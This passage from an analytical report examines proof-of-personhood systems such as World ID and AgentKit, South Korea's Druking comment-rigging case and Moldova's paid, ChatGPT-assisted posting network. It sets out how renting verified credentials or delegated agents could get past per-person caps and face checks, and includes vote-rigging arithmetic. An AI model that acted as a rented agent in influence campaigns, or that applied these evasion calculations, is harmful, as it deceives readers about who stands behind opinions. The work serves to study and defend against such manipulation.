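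A draft of World's technical standards moves the face comparison from the phone to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a remote computer that is supposed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or altering the work inside it. A zero-knowledge proof ties the result to one credential and one request, so nobody can reuse a successful match for something else. A tampered phone can no longer simply report a pass, but users have to send face images to a remote machine, and services have to trust both the enclave and the software that captured the images.

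*BioBind* divides this trust differently. A certified camera signs each new capture, and the user's untrusted phone proves mathematically that the capture matches the enrolled face. In the prototype, this took about two seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds when the researchers trusted the device to do the matching. The images stay on the user's devices, but every user would need a certified camera, and the prototype only simulated one in software.

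World also wants a check to cover a whole interaction, which it calls "human continuity". SecurityBrief describes a version for Zoom that compares the signed image from the Orb, a live selfie, and the video frame that other participants see. This is a sensible defense against a deepfake of a colleague, because it links the face on screen to the person at the phone. It works only where people appear on video, so it can't be used for text posts.

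The new version of World's protocol lets users replace their secret keys and regain a lost account. If a seller can take the money and then reclaim the credential, buyers have reason to pay less, as they did on Idena because of the stake. But this works only if the seller wants the credential back and the recovery process can distinguish the owner from a buyer who already holds the keys. Otherwise, the buyer could replace the keys first and lock the owner out.

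A paid accomplice has the right face and can pass all of these checks. But frequent checks end sales in which someone gets scanned, collects $30 and disappears, because the buyer would have to find that person again for each check.

### How a person links an agent

World released AgentKit, its toolkit for agents, as a beta in March 2026. It works alongside x402, Coinbase and Cloudflare's standard for payments by software. In DL Research's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, Dominik Clemente, an engineer at the World Foundation, explained why payments weren't enough. If agents can pay on their own, whoever has the most money can send enough of them to buy all the tickets to a concert. A seller who wants to limit each person to two tickets needs to know which agents belong to the same person.

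To link an agent in the beta, a person needs an Orb-verified World ID. The agent needs a wallet, which here means a secret key for signing messages and a public address that identifies the signatures. The person links the agent only once, by entering a command with the wallet's address and confirming the request in the World app. A transaction then adds the address to AgentBook, a registry on World's own blockchain that connects the address to an anonymous code called a humanId.

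Exa, which sells web search to software, describes the next steps in its guide *World AgentKit*. An agent requests a search without paying. Exa's server replies that payment is required and attaches a challenge, a short text that includes the site's name, the time and a random value. The agent signs the challenge with its key. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook, finds the humanId, and checks how many free searches that human has left.

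Each human gets 100 free searches a month, however many agents they run. Someone with 50 agents has 100 searches to share among them instead of 5,000. When those run out, the agents have to pay. This is a per-person cap, as described in the first section, applied to requests instead of accounts.

Exa learns that an Orb-verified person registered the wallet and can tell when two wallets belong to the same person, but it doesn't learn who that person is. AgentBook seems to lack some of the privacy that nullifiers provide. Exa describes a lookup that needs only the wallet address, not the name of the service, which suggests that every service would get the same humanId for the same agent. Services that pooled their records could then follow one person's agents from site to site. That would help trace a coordinated campaign, but it would also expose ordinary users' habits.

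The human plays no part once the agent is registered. The agent signs every challenge with its own key, and a valid signature shows only that somebody has that key. The person who confirmed the registration may be asleep, or may never have had the key.

Browserbase's *AgentKit quickstart* describes a looser use of the same registry. Browserbase rents out web browsers for agents to operate, and gives agents with a registered wallet a "Verified" browser that other sites are less likely to take for a bot. It checks the agent's signature only when a session begins, even if the proof expires during the session. The guide lists four steps in the check, ending with the lookup in AgentBook, and none of them counts how many sessions a person has open.

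Ending delegation is the least developed part. Browserbase warns that closing a session doesn't remove the wallet from AgentBook, and its guide gives no command for removing it. Replacing the World ID's keys doesn't obviously help either, because the agent signs with a separate key. An owner who regrets linking an agent could delete the agent's key if they have the only copy, but someone who registered a stranger's wallet can't do that. By the standard of *Delegation Rights*, a link that the owner can't revoke is closer to a transfer than to a delegation.

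### Searches, hats and bank accounts

In June, World opened AgentKit to more people by letting them connect a World ID through an interface called ToolRouter, generate an access key, and give the key to a widely used agent such as Claude Code or Codex. World demonstrated the system by offering 500 hats, one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom took all 500. The cap worked as intended, since no one got an extra hat by using more agents. But the giveaway was a poor test of World ID rental, because few people would pay a stranger to help them get a second hat.

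In October, World introduced a package of tools to help banks counter deepfakes and identity fraud. It combines liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Webrazzi's *Sam Altman'ın World'ünden bankalara özel kimlik doğrulama çözümü* (2026) covered the same launch under the label "World ID for Agents". Unlike a search company, a bank already knows who its customers are and has little use for an anonymous count of humans, but it wants to know whether the customer approved a transfer that an agent has requested.

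In a broader case to websites that month, World argued that sites will block agents that can't show a person is behind a request, citing Amazon's blocking of an agent called Muse. World expects sites to need per-person limits because the number of agents, unlike the number of people, can grow indefinitely.

The uses World proposed at launch were restaurant reservations, tickets, phone numbers and free trials, according to Blockchain News, and later ones involved shopping and banking. None involved posting on social media. The closest use to messaging came from another company. AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, uses AgentKit to give each verified human three free emails, then charges a cent per email. Any server can perform the AgentBook lookup, so a social network would have no technical difficulty adopting the system. But the results so far come from services that ration something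 scarce, where it matters little whose idea a purchase was. Readers of a political post have more reason to care whether the idea came from the verified human.

### The conflict between face checks and delegation

AgentKit makes one kind of World ID rental easier. Before AgentKit, a buyer needed the seller's keys or phone, and a face check could make the credential useless to the buyer. Now the seller can keep the phone, pass any face check in person, and register a wallet that the buyer controls. The registration command in Exa's guide requires a wallet address but doesn't establish whose wallet it is. Requiring a signature from the wallet wouldn't fix this, because the buyer could provide it.

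Checking the person's face again later is the obvious remedy, but each check makes the agent less useful, because the owner wants it to work while they do something else.

| When the system checks the face | What a buyer needs from the verified person | What an honest owner's agent can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the person links the agent | One approval | Everything |
| At the start of each session | One approval per session | Everything until the session ends |
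| Before certain actions | One approval for each of those actions | Everything else |
| Before every action | Someone on call at all times | Nothing |

Exa and Browserbase both belong in the first row. They check the agent's signature repeatedly, but not the owner's face.

The checks take as much time from honest owners as from accomplices, so making them more frequent burdens both. Suppose a face check takes a minute and a buyer pays 12 cents for it, ten times what a minute of work earns at the median Indonesian wage in Ohlhaver and colleagues' study of Idena. A daily check would cost the buyer $3.60 a month for each account. A check before every post, on an account that posts ten times a day, would cost $36 a month. An honest owner who posted as often would spend five hours a month on these checks, and many would give up on the agent or the service long before the buyer ran out of money.

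These sums leave out the work of organizing people. A campaign that wants 500 accounts to respond to a news story within ten minutes needs 500 people to pick up their phones in that time. Idena's operators did something similar, but they knew the time of each ceremony in advance. An unpredictable check would be harder to staff. Accomplices who had lost interest or changed their number would fail it, as would honest owners who couldn't be reached, such as those on a plane.

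Several products require a human only for the actions that matter most. Vercel, which hosts software for developers, lets the builder of an agent require human verification at any step and keeps a record of the verification, according to ForkLog. guardiola31337's *AgentKit*, a community plug-in for the agent software OpenClaw, asks for human approval only when the agent wants to use a protected tool. This makes good sense for a bank transfer, because the owner can let an agent compare prices without approval and then approve the step that moves money.

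Selective approval is harder to apply to influence campaigns, because no single post matters enough to justify an interruption. A fake crowd gets its effect from many unremarkable messages and likes, which a selective system would let through. A network could demand approval for posts on sensitive topics, but it would have to decide which topics are sensitive.

Even a face check before every post would not show that the person meant it. World's proofs can include a signal, which an app could use to tie a face check to the exact text of a message. The proof would then show that a particular human was present and approved those words. But a paid accomplice can approve a message without reading it, and so can an honest owner who is used to tapping "approve" on whatever the assistant writes.

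### Counting agents by the person behind them

World's best argument for AgentKit is that it could help a site count the people behind agents without having to judge their intentions. Clemente said its design was a response to events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some people there pretended to be bots, while others ran large networks of bots, and both distorted the site's measures of activity. A thousand agents run by one person could look like a thousand independent participants, but if they all had to show the same humanId, the site could count them once.

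This would be an improvement over a network that can't tell how many people are behind its accounts. A buyer would gain nothing from having one accomplice register a hundred wallets, because all hundred would be linked to the same code. If the accomplice also registered wallets for a second buyer, the two buyers would have to share the allowance, which makes it harder to sell the same person's backing twice.

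The argument fails when the renter has many people instead of many agents, because 500 accomplices have 500 humanIds. The label "human-backed" could also make their messages more persuasive than messages from an unverified account.

The site that does the counting must also receive the humanId. When an agent uses a Browserbase browser, the sites it visits receive proof that the browser is verified, but not the wallet or World ID behind it. Browserbase presents this as a privacy feature. One person's hundred agents could therefore reach a social network in a hundred verified browsers with nothing to connect them, so the network would have to ask each agent for its own proof.

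Finally, the site has to require the proof from every account. Someone who runs a covert network has no reason to register its agents under one World ID if ordinary accounts work without it. Exa can reward registration with free searches, but a social network has no comparable reward for an operator who wants to look like many people. It also can't yet require Orb verification, because only 18 million people have enrolled.

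## South Korea's comment-rigging case and its real-name rule

Between late 2016 and early 2018, a group led by the South Korean political blogger Kim Dong-won used software to press "like" and "dislike" on comments below news articles through thousands of user accounts. The affair is known as the Druking case, after his pen name. It combined real people's accounts, automated clicks and a political aim several years before language models could write a convincing comment. South Korea had already tried one remedy that people often suggest for fake crowds. From 2007 to 2012, it required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post.

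### Why a few hundred likes mattered

Naver, South Korea's dominant web portal, carries articles from the major news outlets and lets readers comment on them. *Techno Populism and Algorithmic Manipulation of News in South Korea* (Yoon, 2019) cites surveys in which 75.2% of people read news through Naver and about 80% of readers looked at the comments, though only 8.2% had ever written one. Journalists and politicians quoted popular comments as public opinion. Naver added agree and disagree buttons in 2007, and from 2012 readers could sort comments by most liked.

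*Identifying and Quantifying Coordinated Manipulation of Upvotes and Downvotes* (Jeong, Kang and Moon, 2020) describes how groups rig comment rankings by upvoting some comments and downvoting others. Suppose a site ranks comments by likes minus dislikes and each account has one vote per comment. A group with *n* accounts can add *n* to its favorite's score and subtract *n* from the leader's, which closes a gap of 2*n*. With 600 accounts, it can overtake a comment that is almost 1,200 votes ahead.

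The case began with a January 2018 article about the government's plan for a joint women's ice hockey team with North Korea at the PyeongChang Winter Olympics. Likes on two comments criticizing the plan rose from about 700 to more than 40,000, according to The Dissolve's *druking portals and the possibility of opinion manipulation*. The first indictment involved 614 user IDs. If each could like a comment only once, they supplied at most 614 likes per comment. The rest must have come from accounts that prosecutors hadn't yet found or from ordinary readers who saw the comments near the top. Software may therefore only have to supply a comment's early likes.

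### The scale of the clicking

The group's program, King Crab, was a macro, software that repeats a series of actions on command. Special counsel Huh Ik-bum, who led a 60-day investigation, concluded that Druking had shown a prototype to the lawmaker Kim Kyoung-soo in early November 2016 and gained his approval. Kim Kyoung-soo was a close ally of Moon Jae-in, the Democratic Party's front-runner for president, and later became governor of South Gyeongsang Province. The group sped up its work as an early election became more likely. *Druking's opinion rigging ultimately designed to sway 2017 presidential vote* (Kim, 2018) reports that the special counsel's count of rigging cases grew from 1,154 in December 2016 to 7.48 million by May 2017, when Moon won.

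Police published a more detailed count covering January 17 and 18, 2018. Korea JoongAng Daily's *More manipulation by 'Druking'* gives 2,290 IDs, about 20,000 comments on 675 articles, and about 2.1 million clicks. That is roughly 105 clicks per comment and 917 per ID, or an average of one click every three minutes around the clock from each account, too many for each click to express the account holder's considered view.

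The charge against the governor covered about 88.4 million clicks on 1,188,000 comments on Naver and its rival Daum from December 2016 to April 2018, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo... Supreme Court Verdict on the 21st*. Lee (2019), reporting the first verdict, gave 99.7 million clicks. Neither total measures the effect on voters. The special counsel found no evidence that Moon took part and did not determine whether he had gained from the scheme, according to Pulse Uganda's *Ally of South Korean leader conspired to rig online opinion, inquiry finds*.

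### Whose accounts they were

Naver generally let one person hold up to three IDs. The Dissolve reported that Druking's team had "allegedly collected" usernames with verified real names. That wording does not establish whether the usernames were lent, sold or stolen.

Druking's followers could plausibly have lent him their accounts, because they were already organized. In 2014 he founded an online society, the Group for Economic Coevolution, and he later asked its members to entrust him with the voting rights of ten shares each for a campaign on behalf of small shareholders, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Members willing to do that might also have given him their Naver passwords. After the first arrests, police booked 21 more members of his online community, bringing the total to 30 people. Members therefore seem to have taken part, but this doesn't show how many supplied accounts or what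 they knew about how the accounts were used.

Accounts could also be stolen. In 2014 prosecutors charged a man with breaking into the accounts of 25 million Naver users. He had allegedly bought a set of names, IDs and passwords, then used the accounts to send spam, according to The Register's *Naver raver charged over 25 MEEELLION account breach palaver* (2014). He allegedly earned 160 million won, about £90,000 at the time, or less than half a penny per account. The case was unrelated to Druking, but it shows that stolen Naver accounts were available in bulk.

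The final judgment against the governor doesn't distinguish between accounts lent by their owners and accounts taken without consent, and the offense may help explain why. The courts convicted him of obstructing business by interfering with a computer. In a separate case, the Supreme Court of Korea (2021) explained that this crime can consist of entering false information or improper commands that disrupt data processing and put someone's business at risk. The victim is the company that runs the system. The definition doesn't depend on whether an account's owner had agreed to its use, so a court could convict without deciding that question.

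### How the scheme came to light

The identity checks on the accounts didn't expose the group. After people petitioned the president's office about suspicious comments, Naver asked the police to investigate in January 2018. Moon's party filed a complaint on January 31, saying the method resembled one used by the National Intelligence Service's comment unit under earlier governments. The investigation led to three of the party's own members, including Druking.

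Druking's motive was unclear, because he had long supported Moon but his software promoted criticism of Moon's government. He told police he had been testing the program while disguising the operation as a conservative plot. Party officials said he wanted revenge because they had refused to get an associate of his appointed consul general in Osaka.

Kim reports in *'Comment Manipulation' by Druking Kim Dong-won Sentenced to 3 Years* that the Supreme Court upheld Druking's three-year prison sentence in February 2020 for offenses that included comment rigging and bribery. The governor received two years in January 2019. He insisted he hadn't known about the software, but three courts in turn rejected this claim (The Korea Times, 2021). In July 2021 the Supreme Court of Korea (2021) agreed that he had shared the group's intent and made an essential contribution, which made him a joint perpetrator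 even if others ran the program. He lost the governorship and was barred from running for office until five years after the end of his sentence.

The courts cleared him of a separate election offense. Prosecutors said he had offered to recommend Druking's associate for consul general in Sendai in return for continued help in the June 2018 local elections. The High Court acquitted him partly because no specific candidate existed at the time of the offer. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because an offer can concern a candidate who emerges later, but it found too little evidence that this one concerned those elections.

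### Naver's caps and what they could stop

Before the scandal, Naver limited each user to 20 comments a day. It also showed a CAPTCHA when it detected several logins from one IP address or the same comment posted repeatedly. These measures did little about likes, which the group was exploiting.

In April 2018 Naver set a limit of 50 likes and dislikes per day and three comments per article. Users also had to wait 10 seconds between votes and 60 seconds between comments, according to Kang's *Naver Strengthens Comment Policy Ahead of Presidential Election*. Until 2021, people could get around the comment limit by deleting old comments, but Naver then began counting deleted ones too. The comment limit applied to each ID rather than each person, according to HanCinema's *Korean Portals Drag Heels Over Online Opinion-Rigging*.

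The police figures roughly show how much the voting cap would have hindered Druking. At 50 votes each, 2,290 IDs can cast 114,500 votes a day, but police counted roughly 1.05 million a day in January 2018. The group would have needed 21,000 accounts to match that rate under the cap. Over the whole period, though, the charge implies an average of only about 180,000 clicks a day. If the group had 2,290 IDs throughout, the cap would have cut this average by little more than a third.

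The cap also doesn't limit how many accounts can vote on the same comment. All 2,290 could still like one comment below the day's most important article, and then 49 others. The cap forces a campaign to choose its targets, but a few hundred votes early in a busy thread may be all the campaign needs.

A tighter limit, applied to people instead of accounts, would affect few ordinary users. *Trollthrottle* (2020), which proposes limiting how much each person can post on news sites, tested a cap of 20 messages a day against Reddit data from June 2019. The cap would have affected 206,855 of about 6.6 million users, or 3%. Adding limits of 100 a week and 300 a month would have affected only 443 more. One cricket fan wrote 928 comments during a single World Cup match, so even the heaviest posters weren't necessarily malicious.

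Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of Naver's 2018 caps. Jeong and colleagues examined six years of comments on a leading Korean portal using a classifier based only on upvote and downvote counts. They found more than 10,000 threads that were probably manipulated, and a significant increase in recent years, but they didn't compare comments from before and after the caps. Lee, in *War Against Malicious Comments... "Swearing Has Disappeared from Comments"*, reported a fall in abuse by June 2020, but attributed it to AI filters and the closure of comments on entertainment news. Abuse is also a different problem from rigging, because rigged comments can be polite.

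Patient operators can work within daily limits. In 2024 a Korean security institute identified 70 Naver accounts that promoted foreign interests. In *Cross-National Information Attacks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 5,091 comments per account. At 20 a day, an operator could write that many in less than nine months. The researchers used these accounts to train a model, which flagged 23,998 others among about 4 million users. The flags are predictions based on comment content and signs of foreign origin, so they don't prove that anyone directed the accounts.

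Someone repeating Druking's scheme today could have software write the comments as well as like them. In *XDAC*, Go, Kim and colleagues showed Korean comments to four people, who judged 67.1% of the AI-written ones and 72.9% of the genuine ones to be human. The researchers' detector flagged 27,029 of 5.24 million Naver comments from January 2023 to August 2024, about 0.5%, as possibly AI-written. This is weak evidence of how common AI comments were, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human comment in 200 would flag nearly as many even if none were AI-written.

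In April 2025, Naver began warning news outlets about sudden surges in reactions to a comment so that they could change how they sorted the thread, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Implement Measures Against News Comment Manipulation from April 29*. For the local elections of June 2026, it removed comments from below political and election articles and sorted its central comment page only by time. Commenters still had to verify their identity and were limited to three comments per article, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Block Comments at the Bottom of Politics and Election Sections* (2026) reports. Sorting by time makes rigged likes nearly useless no matter how many accounts a group controls, but readers lose a way to find good comments. During those elections, they also lost the discussion beneath the article.

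### The real-name rule of 2007 to 2012

The real-name law first applied to the largest portals and news sites, and from 2009 it covered sites with at least 100,000 visitors a day. These sites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, usually by checking their name and resident registration number, the 13-digit number the state assigns to each citizen. Users could still post under a nickname. The law was meant to discourage abuse by making people traceable, but it did not ensure that each person had only one account or that the registered person was the one posting.

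The real-name rule had a modest effect on abuse. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that abusive comments fell from 13.9% to 13.0% of all comments in the first year. Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti studied a large discussion forum and found that participation fell at first but recovered, and that users became somewhat more restrained. It is hard to tell how much of either change the law caused, because it took effect across the large sites at once and left few comparable sites without it.

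The law also encouraged websites to collect registration numbers. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. A thief who had someone's name and number could try to impersonate that person on other sites that used the same check to tie accounts to real people.

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. According to The Dissolve's summary, the court concluded that it violated freedom of expression, did little to reduce malicious comments and restricted public debate. A separate rule for election campaigns lasted until January 2021. It required internet news sites to verify the names of people who posted support for or opposition to parties and candidates, and to delete such posts if they lacked a verification mark. The court found in *Case on Real-Name Verification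 on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021) that this rule violated the right to anonymous speech, press freedom and users' right to control their personal information.

The election rule was therefore still in force when Moon won in May 2017, the month the special counsel's count of Druking's rigging reached 7.48 million. The rule covered posts, but Druking's group mostly needed clicks. After the scandal, a newspaper and an opposition lawmaker called for a return to real-name comments. But if The Dissolve's account is right, the group had used accounts with verified real names, which would have passed another name check.

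### One account per person, and the people who lend theirs

A strict limit of one account per person would have reduced Druking's supply of accounts by two-thirds at most. If every owner had contributed three IDs, the 2,290 in the police count would have come from at least 764 people. One account from each would still have been more than the 614 in the first indictment. The limit would have made no difference if each ID had come from a different person.

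Restricting people to their own accounts would have mattered far more than limiting each person to one ID. The 30 people whom police had booked could have held 90 IDs under Naver's limit of three each, or 30 under a limit of one, but the group's power came mainly from using other people's accounts. Repeated face checks of the kind World is developing would have forced the group to organize 2,290 willing people instead of just using their passwords.

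When supporters lend their accounts for free, the price *r* in the first section's rental model is zero. Making credentials scarce raises the price of renting an account but does little to discourage these supporters, and investigators have no payments to trace. However, the number of loyal followers limits how many accounts a leader can borrow, while a campaign that pays, as one did in Moldova, can recruit people who don't care about its cause.

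A lent account may also partly reflect its owner's opinion. Someone who let Druking's software like pro-Moon comments because they wanted Moon to win had at least chosen a side, while a person paid by a stranger might not have. Even so, each account looked to readers like an independent person who had read a comment and agreed with it. The lender also had to trust Druking to keep using the account for their shared cause. By January 2018 his software was promoting comments attacking Moon's government. If a supporter had lent an account for the election and never changed the password, the software could have been using it to like those comments.

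## Moldova's paid posters and their AI-written messages

Druking's group used software to click through other people's accounts, whereas a Russia-linked network in Moldova paid people to do the posting themselves. Before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025, the network offered recruits up to 3,000 lei (about $170) a month to attack the pro-European government on TikTok and Facebook, and it trained them to draft posts with ChatGPT. Because the recruits were real people, they could have passed a face check before every post.

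Moldova has about 2.4 million people and lies between Romania and Ukraine. Its governing Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) and its president, Maia Sandu, want the country to join the European Union. The network recruited activists from Victory, the political bloc of the fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor, so some recruits may have shared the network's politics as well as wanting the money.

### Two undercover investigations and one from outside

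The Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă had two reporters inside the network, one of whom left in March 2025. The other, Măriuța Nistor, joined a training group of activists in April under the name Ludmila. In the newspaper's *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)*, she describes attending every call but completing none of the assignments. The coordinators still invited her to join InfoLider, the paid project. She had to do the work there to document the payments, and she received about $70 in cryptocurrency for June and $60 for July. In her first Facebook post, she posed as a young woman who was disappointed by traditional media and wanted to share honest news. After that, she posted what the project assigned.

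The BBC also sent in a reporter, "Ana", who joined 34 other recruits in secret online seminars. According to Moldova Live's *BBC Uncovers Russian-Funded Network Paying Moldovans to Spread Disinformation Before Elections*, a coordinator based in the Transnistrian region promised her 3,000 lei a month. Her instructions included spreading claims that the government planned to falsify the election and that Sandu was involved in child trafficking. The BBC linked at least 90 TikTok accounts to the network.

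The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, worked from public posts. It had been following the network since January 2025 and described 215 of its accounts in *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025). It reviewed the accounts the BBC had identified and found that they belonged to the same operation. It then collected a set of 253 accounts for *Paid to post*, published four days before the election.

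Ziarul de Gardă saw the instructions that coordinators gave InfoLider's recruits the day after Romania's presidential election in May. The recruits were told to post that "the Moldovan scenario is repeating", meaning that people vote for one candidate and another wins. DFRLab's findings match these instructions. It counted 106 videos from the network that day, 77 of them with the same set of hashtags, including #MoldovanScenario, and one video description repeated the assigned message almost word for word.

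The September set of 253 accounts is weaker confirmation because DFRLab chose them partly by whether their messages matched what the undercover reporters had described. DFRLab also considered how often and in what patterns the accounts posted, but a few could belong to people who simply held the same views.

Several sources provide evidence of Russian funding. A coordinator called Adam told recruits that the work was "paid directly from Moscow", according to Radio Moldova's *Moscow-backed disinformation network targets Moldova's elections*. Recruits could take their pay through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank under sanctions. Ziarul de Gardă couldn't trace who had sent Nistor's cryptocurrency, but ten days before the election the police described a similar arrangement in Inspectoratul General al Poliției's *46 de percheziții în dosarul privind coruperea electorală* (2025). They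 said that coordinators in Russia had used Telegram to instruct suspects in Shor's organization to share and comment on disinformation videos. Rubles were still arriving in the suspects' Promsvyazbank accounts while officers searched their homes.

### Quotas, links and pay

InfoLider's coordinators, whom recruits called curators, split the work into North, South and Center regions. In the southern group, they issued an assignment about every two days, with a theme and instructions for posting on it in Russian and Romanian. An assignment required links to a TikTok post, a Facebook post and a Facebook video. Recruits could also choose their own subjects if these had a political or news angle, and one coordinator warned them that a meatball recipe would not count.

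The recruits wrote and posted the messages themselves, with help from AI tools. *Russian-funded disinformation network exposed by BBC in Moldova* reports that they were trained to use ChatGPT in seminars. DFRLab found AI-generated profile pictures, video descriptions and on-screen presenters in the network, but did not count how many posts a language model had written. The coordinators called their goal a "personalized bot farm" and taught recruits to make their accounts look like those of ordinary, unconnected people.

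After posting, recruits sent the links to a Telegram bot, which kept a tally for each person. At the end of June, Nistor's tally showed 26 links approved and three rejected. People also checked the links. In July a coordinator complained that some recruits were resubmitting February posts as new work, and warned them that the checkers had "a trained eye".

Pay depended on how many posts a recruit completed, and a coordinator explained the scale to Nistor using a monthly plan of 100 posts as an example. Recruits who completed 81 or more would get 3,000 lei, those who completed 61 to 80 would get 2,800, and the lowest payment, for 30 to 40, was 600 lei, or about $34. A recruit who completed all 100 would earn about $1.70 per post.

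### What 55 million views can and can't show

DFRLab counted 28,708 posts from the network, with about 55 million views and 2.2 million likes. The views average roughly 1,900 per post, or 23 per inhabitant of Moldova. They don't show how many voters the posts reached, because the total includes repeat viewings and people outside the country. The coordinators also told recruits to like, share and comment on one another's posts, so some of the audience was the network itself.

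Even a genuine view doesn't show that the viewer believed the post or changed their vote. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes a smaller 2026 campaign in which at least 25 accounts drew over 26.3 million engagements while urging people to protest on March 25. The protests never took place despite this attention, though police interest may have been part of the reason.

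PAS won the September election with 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, down from 63. The pro-Russian Patriotic Bloc came second with 24.2% and 26 seats. Nobody knows how people would have voted without the network, so the result doesn't show that it had no effect.

### A cap that might not have removed any accounts

DFRLab found at least 173 accounts on TikTok, 59 on Facebook and 16 on Instagram, and Ziarul de Gardă reported around 200 recruits by August. A personhood check that limited each person to one account per platform might not have removed any of these accounts, because the recruits could still have held around 200 on each platform.

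In general, a cap of *k* accounts per person affects a network with *A* accounts on a platform and *n* people available to verify them only if

*A* > *k* × *n*

With 173 TikTok accounts (*A*) and a cap of one account per person (*k*), the cap removes accounts only when fewer than 173 people are available. If only 100 of the recruits had been active, it would have removed 73 accounts, or 42% of the total. A cap of two would have removed none.

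Not all of the recruits were active, and many appear to have done little. If 200 people had each reached the top pay band in the coordinator's example, they would have produced at least 16,200 posts a month. DFRLab found 12,655 in total from July to September. It may have missed some accounts, since Meta's research tools leave out those with 1,000 followers or fewer, but it would have had to miss most of the network's output for 200 people to have posted at that rate.

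Some recruits also had more than one account. On a call that Ziarul de Gardă recorded, one said he had an extra account on both Facebook and TikTok to keep his work for InfoLider separate from his work for Shor's bloc. The coordinator suggested that another recruit open a second account. A limit of one account per person on each platform would have ruled out such extra accounts.

It would also have burdened recruits with only one paid account. Many presumably already had a personal TikTok account, so they would have had to give it up or use it to post propaganda where their friends could see it. Some might have refused, but $170 a month could have persuaded others, especially those who rarely used the app.

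Many of the profiles had invented identities, and a cap would not have changed that, because a recruit could verify as a unique person and still post as someone who doesn't exist. DFRLab found the same invented people, with the same names and pictures, on several platforms. Readers would still have seen 173 fictional Moldovans, even with a real person running each profile.

Comparing 200 recruits with 173 accounts also assumes that the recruits ran all the accounts. DFRLab noticed that some had posted family pictures before the autumn of 2024 and then switched to political content, which suggests that someone had hijacked or bought them. If so, the original owners' credentials would have covered those accounts, and the recruits could have used their own allowances for other accounts.

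A cap would have made much more difference to a network with few people and many accounts. Moldpres, Moldova's state news agency, reported on a network that grew from 25 core TikTok accounts to almost 500. If 25 people were behind it, a cap of one account each would have cut the network by 95%.

### Paying for labor and paying for access

InfoLider mostly paid for labor. If all 200 recruits had earned the top rate, the monthly bill would have been $34,000, but it was probably much lower, since Nistor earned $60 to $70. The accounts cost almost nothing because recruits opened them as part of the job.

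An AI agent could read the day's theme, write a post, publish it and report the link, which was most of what the recruits did. The network would then need a person only to provide a verified account and pass any later face checks. It would pay for access to the account but no longer pay a wage, as in the rental arrangement in the first section's cost model. Nobody has shown that InfoLider used agents this way, so what follows is inferred from its prices.

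The network also offered the BBC's reporter 200 lei an hour, about $11, to carry out unofficial opinion surveys in the capital, Chisinau. At that rate, paying someone to do a one-minute face check every day would cost 100 lei a month, or about $5.70, for half an hour of their time. The $34,000 that could pay 200 full-time posters would then pay about 6,000 people for access. Even at $34 each, the lowest payment on InfoLider's scale, it would pay 1,000.

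These numbers are probably too favorable to the buyer, because most account owners would want more than an hourly wage for the risk of renting out their accounts. They may lose the accounts, and in Moldova they could also draw police attention. ODIHR (2026), the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reports that the authorities carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people in their campaign against electoral corruption and illegal money.

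But renting out an account requires less of people than selling their labor. A coordinator claimed that the project had called 12,000 activists and 10,000 sympathizers to find its 200 or so recruits, fewer than one in a hundred. The true figures may be different, but the project did need people who would attend evening calls, learn to make videos, keep posting for months and publish a claim that the president was involved in child trafficking. A person who rents out an account doesn't have to do this work and may never read what the account posts.

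Agents would also spare the coordinators some of the trouble of managing recruits. The coordinators had to check for recycled posts, and recruits lost interest when the July pay was late. "Honestly, I no longer feel like working," one wrote. The coordinators stopped giving out assignments for about ten days in early September, less than a month before the election. An agent would have kept posting, though account owners who weren't paid might have refused the next face check.

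The calls also exposed the operation to reporters, because recruits had to know the themes, hashtags and quotas to do their jobs, and an undercover journalist learned them too. An account owner who only had to look into a camera once a day would know far less. Journalists could still discover that someone was renting accounts, but would have more trouble linking the rentals to particular posts.

Later networks in Moldova relied more on AI-generated content, but it's unclear how much labor this saved. *Raport pentru conștientizarea publică a manipulării informaționale* (2026), from the government's Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracarare Dezinformării, describes a network of 259 TikTok accounts that published 14,370 posts between January 1 and April 14, 2026, and received about 115.6 million views. That is about 55 posts per account in three and a half months, close to the 50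 per account that DFRLab found for the paid network from July to September. If AI reduced the work, the operators don't seem to have used the time saved to post more from each account. The center says that AI lowers costs, but doesn't report what this network cost or how many people ran it.

### How the accounts came down

By the time DFRLab published its September findings, platforms had removed most of the 253 accounts. The hashtags had helped to expose them. Recruits could adapt the text of a post but had to copy the hashtags exactly, and the coordinators misspelled some hashtags to track a campaign's reach. Outsiders who knew the misspellings could follow those hashtags too. Accounts also posted at the same times, and two on TikTok had posted nearly identical videos in the same order since they were created.

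Biro, in *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova’s elections*, reports that the Romanian outlet Context.ro built on this evidence by entering DFRLab's hashtags into its own software. It found a group of 128 TikTok accounts, many of which posted almost nothing but AI-generated videos. Sharing a hashtag doesn't prove that the accounts had the same operator, and Context.ro didn't establish who ran them.

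In *Analysis of coordinated inauthentic behavior in Moldova*, Voinea and Ioniță started from popular political hashtags instead. They listed 100 suspicious accounts, at least one of which also appears in DFRLab's August report. Of the 36,338 comments they examined, 10,196 were duplicates. The duplicates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the most common ones were rows of emojis that many real people post. A slogan against PAS appeared 213 times.

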